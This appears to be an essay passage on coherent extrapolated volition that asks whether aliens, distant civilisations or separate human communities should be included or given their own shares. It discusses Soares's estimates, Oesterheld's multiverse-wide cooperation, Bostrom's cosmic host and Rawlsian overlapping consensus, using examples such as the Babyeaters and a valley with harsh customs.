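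A human who is unsure about moral realism may still prefer that human volitions determine the future. If every intelligent species can find the moral truth and care about it, humans will find it too, so relying on them loses nothing. If values depend on ancestry, human volitions are more likely than alien ones to match what she would want on reflection. She would have reason to prefer aliens only if she thought them better at finding the truth. The argument is sound, but a Babyeater could use it to prefer Babyeater volitions, so it cannot be the basis of an agreement between the two species.

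### What evolved species might have in common

The human captain in the story assumes that no species could reach the stars without understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The Babyeaters seem to prove him right when they open with a friendly message and leave their ship undefended. His pilot is less impressed, because the Babyeaters' technology is so much weaker that any shield they could raise would be useless, so they lose nothing by leaving it down.

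There are good reasons to expect some common ground with an alien civilisation. A species of solitary animals would find it hard to accumulate science, and any group that builds spacecraft must have ways to share information, keep agreements and punish cheats. The Babyeaters have all of these, and they ended their wars when they adopted the scientific method, after killing everyone who rejected it. But they also punish parents who spare their children as cheats, which protects the custom of eating children that humans find appalling. Norms of cooperation govern how members of a group treat one another, but don't determine what the group cooperates to do or who belongs to it.

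Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that concern for outsiders depends on accidents of evolution, and he names three that may have combined in human history. People's success came to depend on more than their relatives. They were not clever enough to calculate exactly how much each kind act would benefit their genes. And it all happened too fast for natural selection to trim their generosity to the minimum that helped their genes. An insect-like species whose members live and work only with close relatives would not meet the first condition. Soares imagines ant-people who would otherwise gladly lay eggs in human corpses, but who honour their treaties with humans only because humans are too strong to attack.

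Cooperation of this kind needs no shared morality. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. Soares agrees, and expects little war between advanced civilisations. He thinks both would have reached the limits of technology before they met, so neither could easily destroy the other.

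The case for convergence is strongest for rules about promises, trade and war. It is weak for mercy, privacy, the worth of an individual life and similar values, which someone would most want to know about before including aliens in a CEV.

### Soares's estimates

Soares has put rough numbers on these possibilities, which he stresses are off the cuff, to argue for building superintelligence carefully rather than never. On his scale, people in a "weak utopia" lose more than 5 per cent of the future's potential value but still fill the reachable universe with something at least as good as glorious human civilisations. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling the universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Below that are futures no worse than an empty universe, and then dystopias.

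If humans never built superintelligence and never met anyone stronger, Soares's odds imply an 82 per cent chance of a weak utopia or better. But he thinks they would probably meet someone stronger. He gives a 50 per cent chance that an alien species would overpower them, a 30 per cent chance that an AI which aliens had built and lost control of would do so, and a 20 per cent chance that humans would keep control. This lowers the chance of a weak utopia or better to about 18 per cent. About 16 of those 18 points (0.2 × 82) come from cases in which humans keep control, leaving about 2 for cases in which aliens or their AI take over.

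He does not expect aliens to make the universe horrible either. In the combined estimate, he puts the probability of a "pretty good" future at about 21 per cent. Runaway AIs and unaided humans would contribute very little of this, so he seems to think about two in five futures under alien control would be pretty good. He puts the probability of a future worse than an empty universe at about 3 per cent. He therefore ranks a human CEV first, then humans without superintelligence, then the CEV of a randomly chosen alien species, and finally a misaligned AI, with a large drop at each step.

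Part of his pessimism comes from doubt about whether aliens would be conscious. He puts the odds at two or three to one that few advanced species are, and adds a one in four chance that his whole approach is badly wrong. Many people who study consciousness would reject his starting point, and he does not publish the model behind it. He also measures value by what humans would favour on reflection, so we should expect humans to do best. An alien who used the same method would presumably rank its own species first. The figures are useful for showing how much someone who hopes to befriend aliens still expects to lose if the aliens decide everything.

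### One extrapolation for both species

Suppose 8 billion humans meet 8 trillion members of an insect-like species, the hive. Between them lie 1,001 empty star systems. Humans want all of them for cities, and the hive wants all of them for nests. Each side values every system equally, and every individual on both sides cares equally strongly about the outcome.

The first arrangement is a single CEV with both species in the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's rule of following the advice he would give to terrorists lends this some support. If humans learned that aliens were programming a superintelligence, they would surely advise the aliens to extrapolate everyone the machine would affect. But if the aliens followed Yudkowsky's actual practice, they would extrapolate only themselves.

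Counting heads in this joint CEV would be ruinous for humans, who would make up 0.1 per cent of the base. A machine that added up everyone's wishes would give the hive every star system unless each human cared more than a thousand times as much as each member of the hive. The hive might also have wishes about how humans live. If its members were like Darwin's bees and thought that brothers ought to die everywhere, the combined wishes would be almost perfectly coherent, and the objections of human brothers would have almost no effect.

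A head count also depends on what counts as an individual, which physical facts alone don't settle. Suppose the hive lives in colonies of a million, and each colony thinks and decides as one mind while its members do no more thinking than a nerve cell. The hive then has 8 million minds rather than 8 trillion, and humans outnumber them by a thousand to one. If members do count, a species that breeds quickly can increase its share by hatching more of them.

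Giving each species equal weight avoids both problems, but in this example the two sides then cancel out exactly, because every division of the systems produces the same total. Under CEV's test of coherence, the machine would leave the systems alone, and whichever species arrived first would settle them. Weighting by species also makes one human count for as much as a thousand members of the hive, which is hard to defend to any of those members. Human colonists might split into several species over millions of years, and it would be strange if this entitled their descendants to more of the universe.

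If power determined the weights instead, the stronger side would get everything. Suppose humans could seize three times as much territory as the hive in a war. Humans would then have three times the weight, and a machine that added up wishes would give them all 1,001 systems. The hive could keep part of the territory by fighting, so it would have no reason to join such a scheme.

These results are so extreme because neither side ever has enough. If humans could satisfy all their wishes with ten systems, and the hive had more than it could use, even a head count might leave humans their ten. Some wishes, such as a wish for a comfortable life, need only limited resources, and the universe has enough for a great many comfortable lives. But a wish to fill every planet with nests can't be fully satisfied while humans keep any planets for themselves.

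The Superhappies' proposal illustrates another drawback of joint extrapolation. They would combine the values of the three species and then remake everyone to fit the result. A human would be satisfied afterwards, but only because the change had given her new wishes. What everyone ended up wanting would also depend on the order in which the species met. If humans met ten species one after another and merged on equal terms each time, their original values would make up one part in 1,024 of the final mixture, compared with one part in eleven if all the species had met and merged at once.

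### Separate extrapolations that bargain

In the second arrangement, each species has a machine that follows its own CEV, and the two machines negotiate, so neither species has to adopt the other's values. Soares thinks this matters most when there are victims. He imagines that the ant-people are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentle species that has not yet developed advanced technology. In his view, humans should offer the ant-people something in exchange for the Fuzzies' safety, rather than care less about the Fuzzies as a concession to ant-people who do not care about them.

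The Babyeaters could be offered a similar deal. Suppose humans would give up as many as 200 star systems to save the Babyeater children, and the Babyeaters would agree to eat only young that cannot feel in exchange for at least 50. Any number between the two leaves both sides better off by their own standards. But the deal must also cover children not yet born, or the Babyeaters could demand more systems for each generation. And if the custom is so sacred to them that no number of systems would be enough, no such deal is possible.

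Nash's bargaining formula divides the disputed systems less harshly than adding up wishes does. If neither side would get anything without a deal, weighting each species by its population gives humans one system and the hive a thousand, while weighting the species equally gives each about 500. The formula can also account for power. If humans would win 600 systems in a war, the hive would win 200, and the fighting would ruin the other 201, then a deal saves those 201 and the two sides split them equally. Humans get about 700 systems in total and the hive gets about 300.

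| Systems for humans, out of 1,001 | Weight by head | Weight by species | Weight by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint CEV that adds up wishes | 0 | Any number | 1,001 |
| Two CEVs that bargain | 1 | About 500 | About 700 |

One clear advantage of bargaining by power is that neither side can gain by walking away. It would also probably happen without any plan. Soares reasons that if aliens had arisen much closer or much earlier, they would already have reached Earth, and he concludes that the nearest are probably more than 100 million light-years away. By the time of a meeting, each civilisation would long since have chosen its own goals and filled its own region of space. The programmers of a human CEV would have no alien minds to extrapolate, so at most they could write a rule for what to do when aliens turned up.

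On the other hand, power at such a meeting would largely depend on which species evolved first and how empty its surroundings were. Soares considers a case where humans hold three times as much territory as their neighbours. He thinks humans should not give up a third of theirs to make the shares equal, because he expects human-run stars to contain far more value, although he says people care a great deal about fairness. The neighbours would have little reason to accept that estimate. A species with no power would get nothing from a bargain. The Fuzzies are safe only because humans want to protect them, and no machine will negotiate for the Babyeater children unless the Babyeater CEV counts them.

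### A human extrapolation that cares about aliens

The third arrangement keeps aliens out of the base and relies on human concern for them. Soares expects that concern to be considerable. He thinks humans would, on reflection, keep a broad sympathy for strange minds, and would go on being kind to the ant-people even if the ant-people never returned the kindness. He sees this sympathy as a fact about humans and finds nothing inconsistent in human values that extend beyond humans.

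How much the hive would get depends on whether human concern for it grows with its numbers. People today often care hardly more about a thousand victims than about ten. If extrapolated humans still felt this way, they might treat the hive as a single neighbour and think half the systems a generous gift. But CEV is supposed to correct errors of reasoning, and many people would consider this insensitivity to numbers an error. Suppose the extrapolated humans decided that every individual matters, and that a member of the hive matters a hundredth as much as a human. With a thousand times as many members, the hive would count for ten times as much as humanity, and humans who acted on these totals would give it every system. Basing CEV only on humans therefore doesn't guarantee that humans keep anything, though they would at least have chosen to give it up.

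Even if the extrapolated humans had no sympathy for the hive, they would want to avoid a war that ruined 201 systems, so they would offer it roughly the 300 systems it could win by bargaining. A hive too weak to fight would get nothing. The hive would have the same reason to object to this arrangement as women would have to object to a men-only CEV.

For adult Babyeaters, human concern would be worse than indifference. Humans who came to care about the species would care most about the children in the pens, and a powerful human CEV would presumably stop the adults from eating them. The children would be better off than under either of the other arrangements, but the adults would lose the practice that gives their lives meaning, and the machine that stopped them would have modelled their wishes only to predict them. Anyone who thinks this is a good result is relying on the human answer to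 the moral question, as Yudkowsky's theory says they must.

Humans could try to combine the last two arrangements by bargaining with civilisations strong enough to bargain and caring for the rest. Soares suggests that the future might go much better if humans guided a young species that had not yet reached the stars, but he remains very unsure whether they should. The Superhappies were in that position towards humanity. They cared about what humans felt, thought carefully about how to help, and concluded that human children should never feel pain again.

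## Civilisations that never meet

Humans and the hive can threaten each other, or promise star systems and hand them over. If there are many civilisations, most may never be able to do either. The universe probably extends far beyond the part astronomers can observe, and may be infinite, so a distant species might never send humans even a radio signal. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argues that humans and that species would each still have a reason to serve the other's values. By "multiverse" he means any universe, or collection of universes, large enough to hold many civilisations that cannot reach one another.

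### Cooperation without contact

Oesterheld begins with a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people get the same letter and reply in private with C or D. A player who writes C earns each of the other nineteen 2 dollars, and a player who writes D earns 5 dollars for themselves. Everyone gets 38 dollars if all write C and 5 dollars if all write D. But each player gets 5 dollars more by writing D, whatever the others do.

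Now suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of one woman, reading the letter in identical rooms. She cannot affect what they write, but they will write whatever she writes, so she should expect 38 dollars if she writes C and 5 if she writes D. Hofstadter thought the same reasoning, which he called superrationality, should lead any group of people to cooperate if they reason well and know this about one another. When he played a version of the game with twenty friends, fourteen defected, and some of the six who cooperated did so for other reasons; one did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

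Distant civilisations are in a similar position if they care about what happens in each other's part of the universe. Suppose one civilisation values wilderness anywhere in the universe, and another values music anywhere. Each can make 10 units of its own favourite, or split its effort and make 7 units of each. Splitting can produce more in total because a planet already full of forest gains little from one more forest. The table gives total wilderness first, then total music.

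| | Music lovers make only music | Music lovers share |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness lovers make only wilderness | 10, 10 | 17, 7 |
| Wilderness lovers share | 7, 17 | 14, 14 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. The wilderness lovers' choice has no effect on the music lovers, so sharing reduces the amount of wilderness by 3 units either way, from 10 to 7 if the music lovers don't share and from 17 to 14 if they do. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcome someone should expect once she has chosen it. If the two civilisations reason so similarly that they are sure to choose alike, the wilderness lovers should expect 14 units if they share and 10 if they don't.

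Sharing can be worthwhile even if the two civilisations do not always choose alike. If each civilisation is 80 per cent likely to choose as the other does, the wilderness lovers can expect 7 + 0.8 × 7 = 12.6 units from sharing and 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 11.4 from not sharing. At 60 per cent, sharing gives 11.2 and not sharing gives 12.8. Sharing is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the other side shares by more than 3/7, or about 43 percentage points.

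### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. Their standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. In an earlier survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 30 per cent of philosophers would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

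A common objection to evidential reasoning involves a gene that causes both fatal throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum. Gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die of an abscess, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Chewing is bad news because people who chew usually have the gene, but giving up gum for that reason would be foolish. Oesterheld replies that the gene creates this correlation by influencing people's choices, whereas two superrational players choose alike because they work through the same argument. Similarly, two children who divide 507 by 13 correctly must get the same answer. Some newer decision theories, including one that Yudkowsky proposed, recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy.

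No experiment could settle the dispute, because the theories differ on what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. If a woman cooperates with her copy and wins, a causal decision theorist can say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have won more by defecting.

The causal theorist accepts part of the conclusion in one special case. If a woman knows that someone will copy her tonight, she can bind herself today to cooperate, which will cause her copies to cooperate too. But a distant civilisation is not a copy of anyone's future self, so this gives her no reason to help it. Whether a human CEV would share with strangers it can never reach may therefore depend on which decision theory it uses, and people's extrapolated volitions might disagree about that.

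### How much one choice reveals about another

A distant species would differ greatly from humans, so a human decision may be very weak evidence about what that species will do. Oesterheld answers that the number of civilisations could make up for this. If a human decision to share makes each of a billion civilisations 1 percentage point more likely to share, humans can expect 10 million more of them to do so. This holds even if countless others never consider the question.

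This answer leaves out that the same decision is also evidence about civilisations with the same values. Suppose that a billion civilisations value wilderness, a billion value music, and one of the wilderness lovers decides to share. If this makes all the others 1 percentage point more likely to share, then 10 million more music lovers each add 7 units of wilderness, while 10 million more wilderness lovers each give up 3. The net gain is 70 million − 30 million = 40 million units. If the decision is only a tenth as informative about music lovers, they add just 7 million units, and the wilderness lovers lose 23 million overall. Multiplying the number of both kinds of civilisation by the same factor makes the gain or loss larger but does not change which choice is better.

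*Implications of ECL*, a 2023 essay that uses the newer name "evidential cooperation in large worlds", gives rough guesses about this ratio. It suggests that a person's decisions are at least a tenth as informative about people with different values as about people with the same values. It also says it would be surprising if the argument justified giving a random alien species more than half the weight of one's own values. At a ratio of one half, the wilderness lovers would gain 35 million units and lose 30 million, so sharing would barely be worthwhile. At a tenth, they should help only when the other side gains more than ten times what they give up. The argument may therefore support favours to distant strangers that require little sacrifice, but not anything close to an equal partnership.

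Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what humans do. Oesterheld thinks this is rare, because learning that one randomly chosen civilisation had cooperated would raise anyone's estimate of how many others do. Such opposition is also mathematically limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

Cooperation can also break down if the civilisations learn what each other does. Whether the wilderness lovers found out that the music lovers share or that they don't, they would do best to make only wilderness. If the music lovers share, this gets the wilderness lovers 17 units instead of 14. The music lovers would reason in the same way, and both would end up with 10. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who tells each player in Hofstadter's game how the others will vote, after which nearly everyone defects. He proposes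 that people act as they would have committed to act before they had the information.

This is awkward for CEV, which idealises people partly by giving them more knowledge. An extrapolated woman who learned what distant species do before committing to help them might have no reason left to do so, whereas she might help them all her life if she committed first. The programmers would therefore influence her volition by choosing the order in which the machine gives her facts. *Implications of ECL* suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until the systems and their makers are more competent.

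### What the compromise would contain

Oesterheld argues that all the cooperating civilisations should maximise the same weighted sum of their values, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A civilisation that gave its own values extra weight would sometimes take a small benefit for itself when it could have given a slightly larger one to another. If every civilisation did this, they would all miss out on gains.

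The weights are harder to choose when the civilisations have unequal resources. Suppose the music lovers have only a tenth of the wilderness lovers' resources, so they can make 1 unit of music or 0.7 units of each good. If both sides put all their resources into making both goods, the wilderness lovers get 7 + 0.7 = 7.7 units, which is less than the 10 they could make alone. If the wilderness lovers instead put only a tenth of their resources into making both goods, they get 9.7 + 0.7 = 10.4 units and the music lovers get 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Each side then gets 0.4 units more than it would alone.

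Oesterheld starts from equal gains, but he thinks each side's gain should probably be proportional to what it contributes. In this example, the wilderness lovers would gain about 0.55 and the music lovers about 0.055. He accepts that under such a rule a billionaire's values would count for far more than a beggar's, which most people would consider unfair as a moral principle. He finds variance normalisation one promising way to set the weights, but it let Bob, the man with a single wish, outvote billions of people, and the same problem would arise if Bob lived in another galaxy.

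Someone must also guess what the distant civilisations want. Oesterheld suggests starting with how evolution and culture shape values, and with the values of people on Earth who accept his argument. Only the aliens' hopes for places they will never see are relevant, so humans don't need to know how aliens want their friends to treat them. People's hopes for distant societies give a clue. In a 2013 study, Bain and colleagues asked participants to imagine how policies such as legalising marijuana would change society by 2050. Participants tended to support a policy if they expected it to make people more caring and moral, while their predictions about crime, poverty or technology had less influence. Oesterheld treats this finding as tentative, and it concerns future humans rather than aliens.

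He expects concerns such as welfare and justice to be more common across the universe than loyalty to a particular scripture or country. A compromise would therefore move resources towards the common concerns, and people who care most about something local could lose out. A group devoted to one sacred mountain might get very little help from other civilisations in return for its own.

Wrong guesses about what the other civilisation wants could cancel all the gains from sharing. In the original example, if both civilisations share, each gets 7 units from its own efforts plus whatever part of the other's 7 matches what it wanted. That part must be more than 3/7 for either side to gain. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a machine that understood everything about them except boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Oesterheld thinks such a future would still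 be much better than one full of suffering, and he points out that a future that narrowly fails to match one species' values may please another species instead.

People can also misjudge others' idealised values in their own favour. Oesterheld is tempted to think that environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But he realises that an environmentalist could equally decide that Oesterheld would want nature left alone if he spent more time contemplating its beauty. Neither would accept the idealised values that the other attributes to him. The programmers of a CEV face the same temptation, but they can at least study the people whose volition they extrapolate.

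Both Oesterheld and *Implications of ECL* expect later and wiser agents to estimate the compromise much better than anyone can now. That makes it reasonable to leave the calculation to a superintelligence, but it also means nobody can yet say what they would be agreeing to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later work on the idea but says the idea is not a current research priority for the organisation.

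### Who takes part

A species can join the compromise only if it cares about events in distant places, and if others can find out what it values, help it and gain from its cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who could not survive under the physical laws of this universe, so humans could do nothing for it. Humans could also do little for a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who valued only new theorems, since the mathematicians would prove anything interesting themselves.

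The members can cooperate even if they can't repay one another. Oesterheld describes a long line of players, each of whom can give 5 dollars to the person behind her or keep 2 dollars. Nobody can reward the person who gave to her. But if the players reason alike and don't know their places in the line, a player who gives can expect that the person in front of her gave too, so she gets 5 dollars instead of 2. If the players know their places, the first has no reason to give because nobody is in front of her. The second player can work this out and also keeps her money, and so on down the line.

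Civilisations could form a similar line, from strong to weak. A civilisation that finds a much weaker one has a reason to spare it, because its own choice is evidence about how a stronger civilisation would treat it. The ant-people would therefore have a reason to spare the Fuzzies if the Fuzzies could reason this way and the ant-people had not ruled out the existence of a stronger civilisation.

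However, cooperators can leave out everyone who doesn't reason superrationally, because no cooperator needs to fear being excluded on that ground. This excludes pigs, human infants and the Babyeater children in the pens, as well as any species of careful thinkers who are convinced that causal decision theory is correct. Neither suffering nor intelligence is enough for a being to be included, so the compromise is a poor guide to whose interests matter morally.

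Beings left out of the compromise can still benefit if some cooperators care about them. Oesterheld suspects that many distant cooperators would disapprove of how humans treat animals. A human CEV that joined the compromise might then close factory farms, partly to satisfy those cooperators. Pigs could then do better than under a CEV that followed only human wishes, but they would still depend on other beings' goodwill. Moret's sentientist CEV would instead count the pigs' own volitions.

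### Norms that humans did not make

A compromise weighted by resources would mostly reflect the values of the most powerful civilisations. Nick Bostrom considers what humans might owe such powers in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The cosmic host is his term for whatever beings' preferences or agreements dominate on the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, the builders of a simulation that humans live in, or gods. Bostrom argues that the host may have norms about the creation of superintelligence, and that humans may have moral and prudential reasons to build a machine that respects those norms. He thinks insisting on human norms at all costs could be arrogant, like ignoring the neighbours' customs because one is sure of one's own convictions.

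The prudential reason is strongest if the host can reward or punish newcomers, or if humans hope that other newcomers will behave well too. In a 2014 passage that Oesterheld quotes, for example, Bostrom hoped that other civilisations would build AIs capable of such cooperation, and thought that a human decision to do so might make this more likely. The moral reason depends on what the norms are. If the host consisted of Superhappies, its norms might forbid anyone to create a child who could feel pain. People who value their capacity for grief could have a good reason to obey a powerful host without thinking its norms are right.

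The programmers could take the host's norms into account without putting the host in the extrapolation base. If they extrapolated humans who knew that the host existed, those humans could decide whether to respect its norms, obey them out of fear or resist them. Humans today have no way to find out what the norms are, and anyone who claimed to know them could use that claim to override everyone else's wishes.

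### Why Yudkowsky leaves distant minds out

On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers putting every sapient being that the machine believes to exist, anywhere in the multiverse, into the extrapolation base from the start. He rejects this partly because many of them might have volitions as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive. He also argues, much as he does about animals, that human volitions can add these beings later and that the beings are not here to protest.

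Oesterheld's compromise would also give distant values some weight, but only because a human CEV expected human values to gain. A base that included every sapient being would count them all even if none of them ever did anything for human values, and humans would be a tiny part of it. Under the compromise, the CEV could stop counting distant values if it found a flaw in the argument or concluded that nobody else existed. Oesterheld therefore sees advantages in building an AI that reasons well about decisions and letting it discover the compromise. If the programmers wrote alien values into its goal and the argument turned out to be wrong, he thinks the result would be much worse than if they had used their own values.

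The compromise does not fully protect humans from the values that Yudkowsky fears, because cruel agents can also reason superrationally. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists who play Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars. They do best by cooperating, which makes their victims suffer more. If civilisations like the Babyeaters were common and accepted the argument, the compromise would give some weight to their wish to eat children. A human CEV would join only if it expected human values to gain overall, but such a deal could still help some Babyeaters continue their custom. Some extrapolated humans might find that intolerable, and the rule for combining human volitions would have to determine whether they could block the deal.

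Yudkowsky remarks that distant beings are not here to protest. If Oesterheld is right, this is a weaker reason for ignoring them, because human programmers who leave out everyone too far away to complain have some evidence that distant programmers will leave out humans. But this need not be bad for either species, since each could extrapolate the volition of its own members, and both extrapolations could then decide to share.

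The programmers' choice of whose volition to extrapolate would matter even if every superintelligence eventually adopted the same compromise. With m equally powerful civilisations, each would determine about 1/m of the compromise, and m machines would act on it. Each civilisation's values would therefore have about as much total influence as if one machine followed only those values. If the human machine extrapolated only the head of one company, his values would replace humanity's in the compromise that every machine followed.

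## Dividing the future instead of combining values

Combining people's wishes produces one policy for everyone, but some people would rather have a place of their own. For example, a valley of 50,000 people might believe that a life should end when the body wears out, while nearly everyone else, under extrapolation, would want the machine to abolish ageing. The valley's adults would still object after any amount of reflection, but they are only about six people in every million, so their objection hardly lowers the plan's coherence. They don't mind if everyone else stays young, as long as the machine leaves the valley alone.

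Granting the valley self-rule would take almost nothing from anybody else. But parents there also beat disobedient children, and every autumn the villagers kill goats slowly in a religious rite. Self-rule would leave the adults in control of those children and goats. Dividing the future also wouldn't satisfy people like the preservers, who want every planet in the solar system to stay untouched, not just one of their own.

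### The one-way hatch

Yudkowsky accepts that separate wishes might make sense as a final arrangement. He starts with a collective procedure because people could move from it to separate wishes but not back, and he calls this a "one-way hatch". If the programmers started with separate wishes, they would have to define correctly, on their first try, what an individual is, where each individual's control ends and what happens when two people's wishes conflict.

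Yudkowsky's main examples are people whose own volitions may be a poor guide to what they need. Besides infants, he mentions people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would consider a rescue. A machine that served only individuals would consider a patient's family only if the patient's own volition called for it. Some people may care so much about individual rights that they would give every infant a private universe, whatever the grieving parents thought. Yudkowsky compares this to following philosophy off a cliff, though he admits that a later civilisation might side with the infants' freedom. If it did, he argues, the majority could correct his mistake and no harm would come of it.

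Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to himself. He might find out that he belongs to the 5 per cent of humanity whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism, and that he threw away his one chance to free everybody. He would accept that, because he doesn't know now whether libertarianism is right. A reader, Christian Rovner, wanted a minority's rights to have power only over the minority itself, and said that libertarians do not impose their views on others. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner should go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to build a procedure that allows coercion. He added that he would start with individuals if the hatch opened the other way.

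That answer works as a reply to a demand that all of humanity live by separate wishes. The people in the valley ask for less, since exempting 50,000 people leaves everyone else free to decide things together. But the exemption does impose something on the valley's children, and Yudkowsky's worry about infants applies to them.

### Whether only one direction is open

A collective procedure can also take steps that nobody can undo. If the selfish 80 per cent made the other 20 per cent grow up like them, nobody would still want self-rule. A permanent bill of rights, which Yudkowsky thinks humanity might choose, could protect the valley or rule out its way of life. Starting with a collective procedure keeps self-rule possible, but the majority decides whether the valley gets it.

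People who each control their own affairs can still agree to pool them, as the founders of a club do, but they cannot bind anyone who refuses. Universal agreement is very unlikely in a large population. If each of 8 billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the probability that everyone agreed would be about e⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000.

The programmers could add their own escape hatch by letting a large majority, such as 99 per cent, redraw the limits of each person's control. People could then correct mistakes, and any group larger than 1 per cent could block a change that threatened it. The valley's population is far too small to do so. A higher threshold would better protect small groups but make mistakes harder to correct, so the programmers have a range of options between Yudkowsky's two.

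Yudkowsky describes something in between. He hopes humanity will choose a few universal background rules that everybody can learn, rather than have the machine optimise every detail of people's lives. These rules would work like laws of nature, as ageing and death do now. The valley could keep most of its customs under them, but its people object to the new rule about ageing, so they would need an opt-out from it. An adult could use the opt-out for herself. It is harder to say whether she could also use it for her newborn son.

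### A separate volition for each culture

Another way to divide the decision is by culture. In *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*, Sołoducha proposes a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition". The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. Its researchers found three broad clusters of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young over the old, for example, was weaker in the Eastern cluster. Sołoducha wants autonomous machines to earn what the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls active trust, which must be continually renewed because tradition no longer supplies it. A machine that extrapolated each cluster's volition separately might earn more of this trust than one that gave every culture the same answer.

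Clustering can greatly reduce the number of people who are overruled. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in one region favour a rule and 80 per cent in another region of the same size oppose it. Any single policy overrules half of the people, while letting each region follow its majority overrules only a fifth. But the valley is too small to form its own cluster, and would be outvoted in whichever cluster contained it.

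In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider more flexible groups. They give the example of friends who disagree about where to have dinner and split up, so that nobody has to eat somewhere they really dislike. Designers could group people in advance, for example by country, or form the groups after collecting everyone's views. People who found an existing AI unsatisfactory might also pool resources and build another. Conitzer and colleagues warn that this could divide people needlessly, and that AIs with different goals could come into conflict.

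Unlike the friends in this example, who choose their own restaurant, a child doesn't choose her community, and grouping people by opinion could make things worse for her. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In a mixed population, most adults around a beaten child don't share this belief, and some may step in. If the machine put everyone who approved of beating into the same communities, the child would have nobody to turn to. The goats would likewise lose any neighbours who pitied them.

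Clustering also affects the extrapolation, because the machine must decide with whom people would have "grown up farther together". A valley child who grew up among villagers might come to approve of the beatings, just as the child-eating aliens approve of their custom. The same child might condemn the beatings if the machine extrapolated her with all of humanity. Drawing a border around the valley before the extrapolation therefore partly determines its children's volitions.

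How much a preserver values a share of the planets depends on why she wants them wild. Suppose the machine gives each of the three groups a third of the planets, and count getting all of them as worth 1 to her. If she wants as much wilderness as possible, a third of the planets is worth 0.33, the same as a one-in-three chance of getting them all. If the first few wild planets matter most to her, so that the value of a share is its square root, a third is worth 0.58. But if settling any planet spoils the wilderness on the others, so that the value is the share squared, a third is worth only 0.11, and she would rather draw lots for the whole solar system.

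### Paying others to change

Groups that care about what happens in one another's territory may do better by making deals, as Sen's paradox suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ (*Moral Trade*, 2015). For example, a vegetarian might agree to donate to fight poverty if a friend who cares more about poverty gives up meat, and both would think the exchange made the world better.

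Suppose that an equal division gives each group ten worlds, and that six of the settlers' ten are too cold for cities. The settlers promise to leave those six untouched if the preservers give them one warm world. The settlers then have five habitable worlds instead of four, and the preservers have secured 15 wild worlds instead of 10. But if the settlers would have left the cold worlds alone anyway, there would have been 16 wild worlds without the deal, and the preservers have given up a world and gained nothing. Ord sees this as a general obstacle to moral trade. Each side must trust that the other will keep its promise and that it would have acted differently without the deal. A machine that models people's minds could check this much better than the parties can.

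Outsiders could also pay the valley to end the goat rite. If they paid one field for every ten goats spared, the villagers could raise the payment from ten fields to fifty by enlarging their herd from 100 goats to 500. A single payment to end the rite permanently would avoid this problem. But some customs may have no price. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) note in *Societal and technological progress* that many cultures put sacred values above survival.

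Trade also makes the goats' safety depend on how much outsiders will offer for it. A deal to stop the beatings has the same weakness, and it treats beating a child as a right that parents may sell. The child is not a party to the deal and receives nothing in exchange, although she presumably benefits if it succeeds.

### Limits that different moralities could share

No group would have to make concessions to secure a limit that every group already accepted for its own reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that people with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same basic principles of justice, each from within their own outlook. He called this an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a truce. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should uphold the true faith, so any tolerance between them would have ended once one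 side was strong enough to win. A superintelligence could make whoever controlled it that strong, so a truce would give the valley little protection.

Iason Gabriel applied Rawls's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to identify the one true morality. One possible basis for an overlapping consensus is human rights, which people have defended from within Western, Islamic, African and Confucian traditions.

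People can agree on the wording of a principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly every state has ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which calls for protection from all forms of physical violence. Yet Kazeev and Phan report that corporal punishment at home is still lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. The valley's parents could sincerely support a ban on cruelty to children and still beat their own, because they do not think that beating is cruel. A consensus on human rights would also do nothing for the goats.

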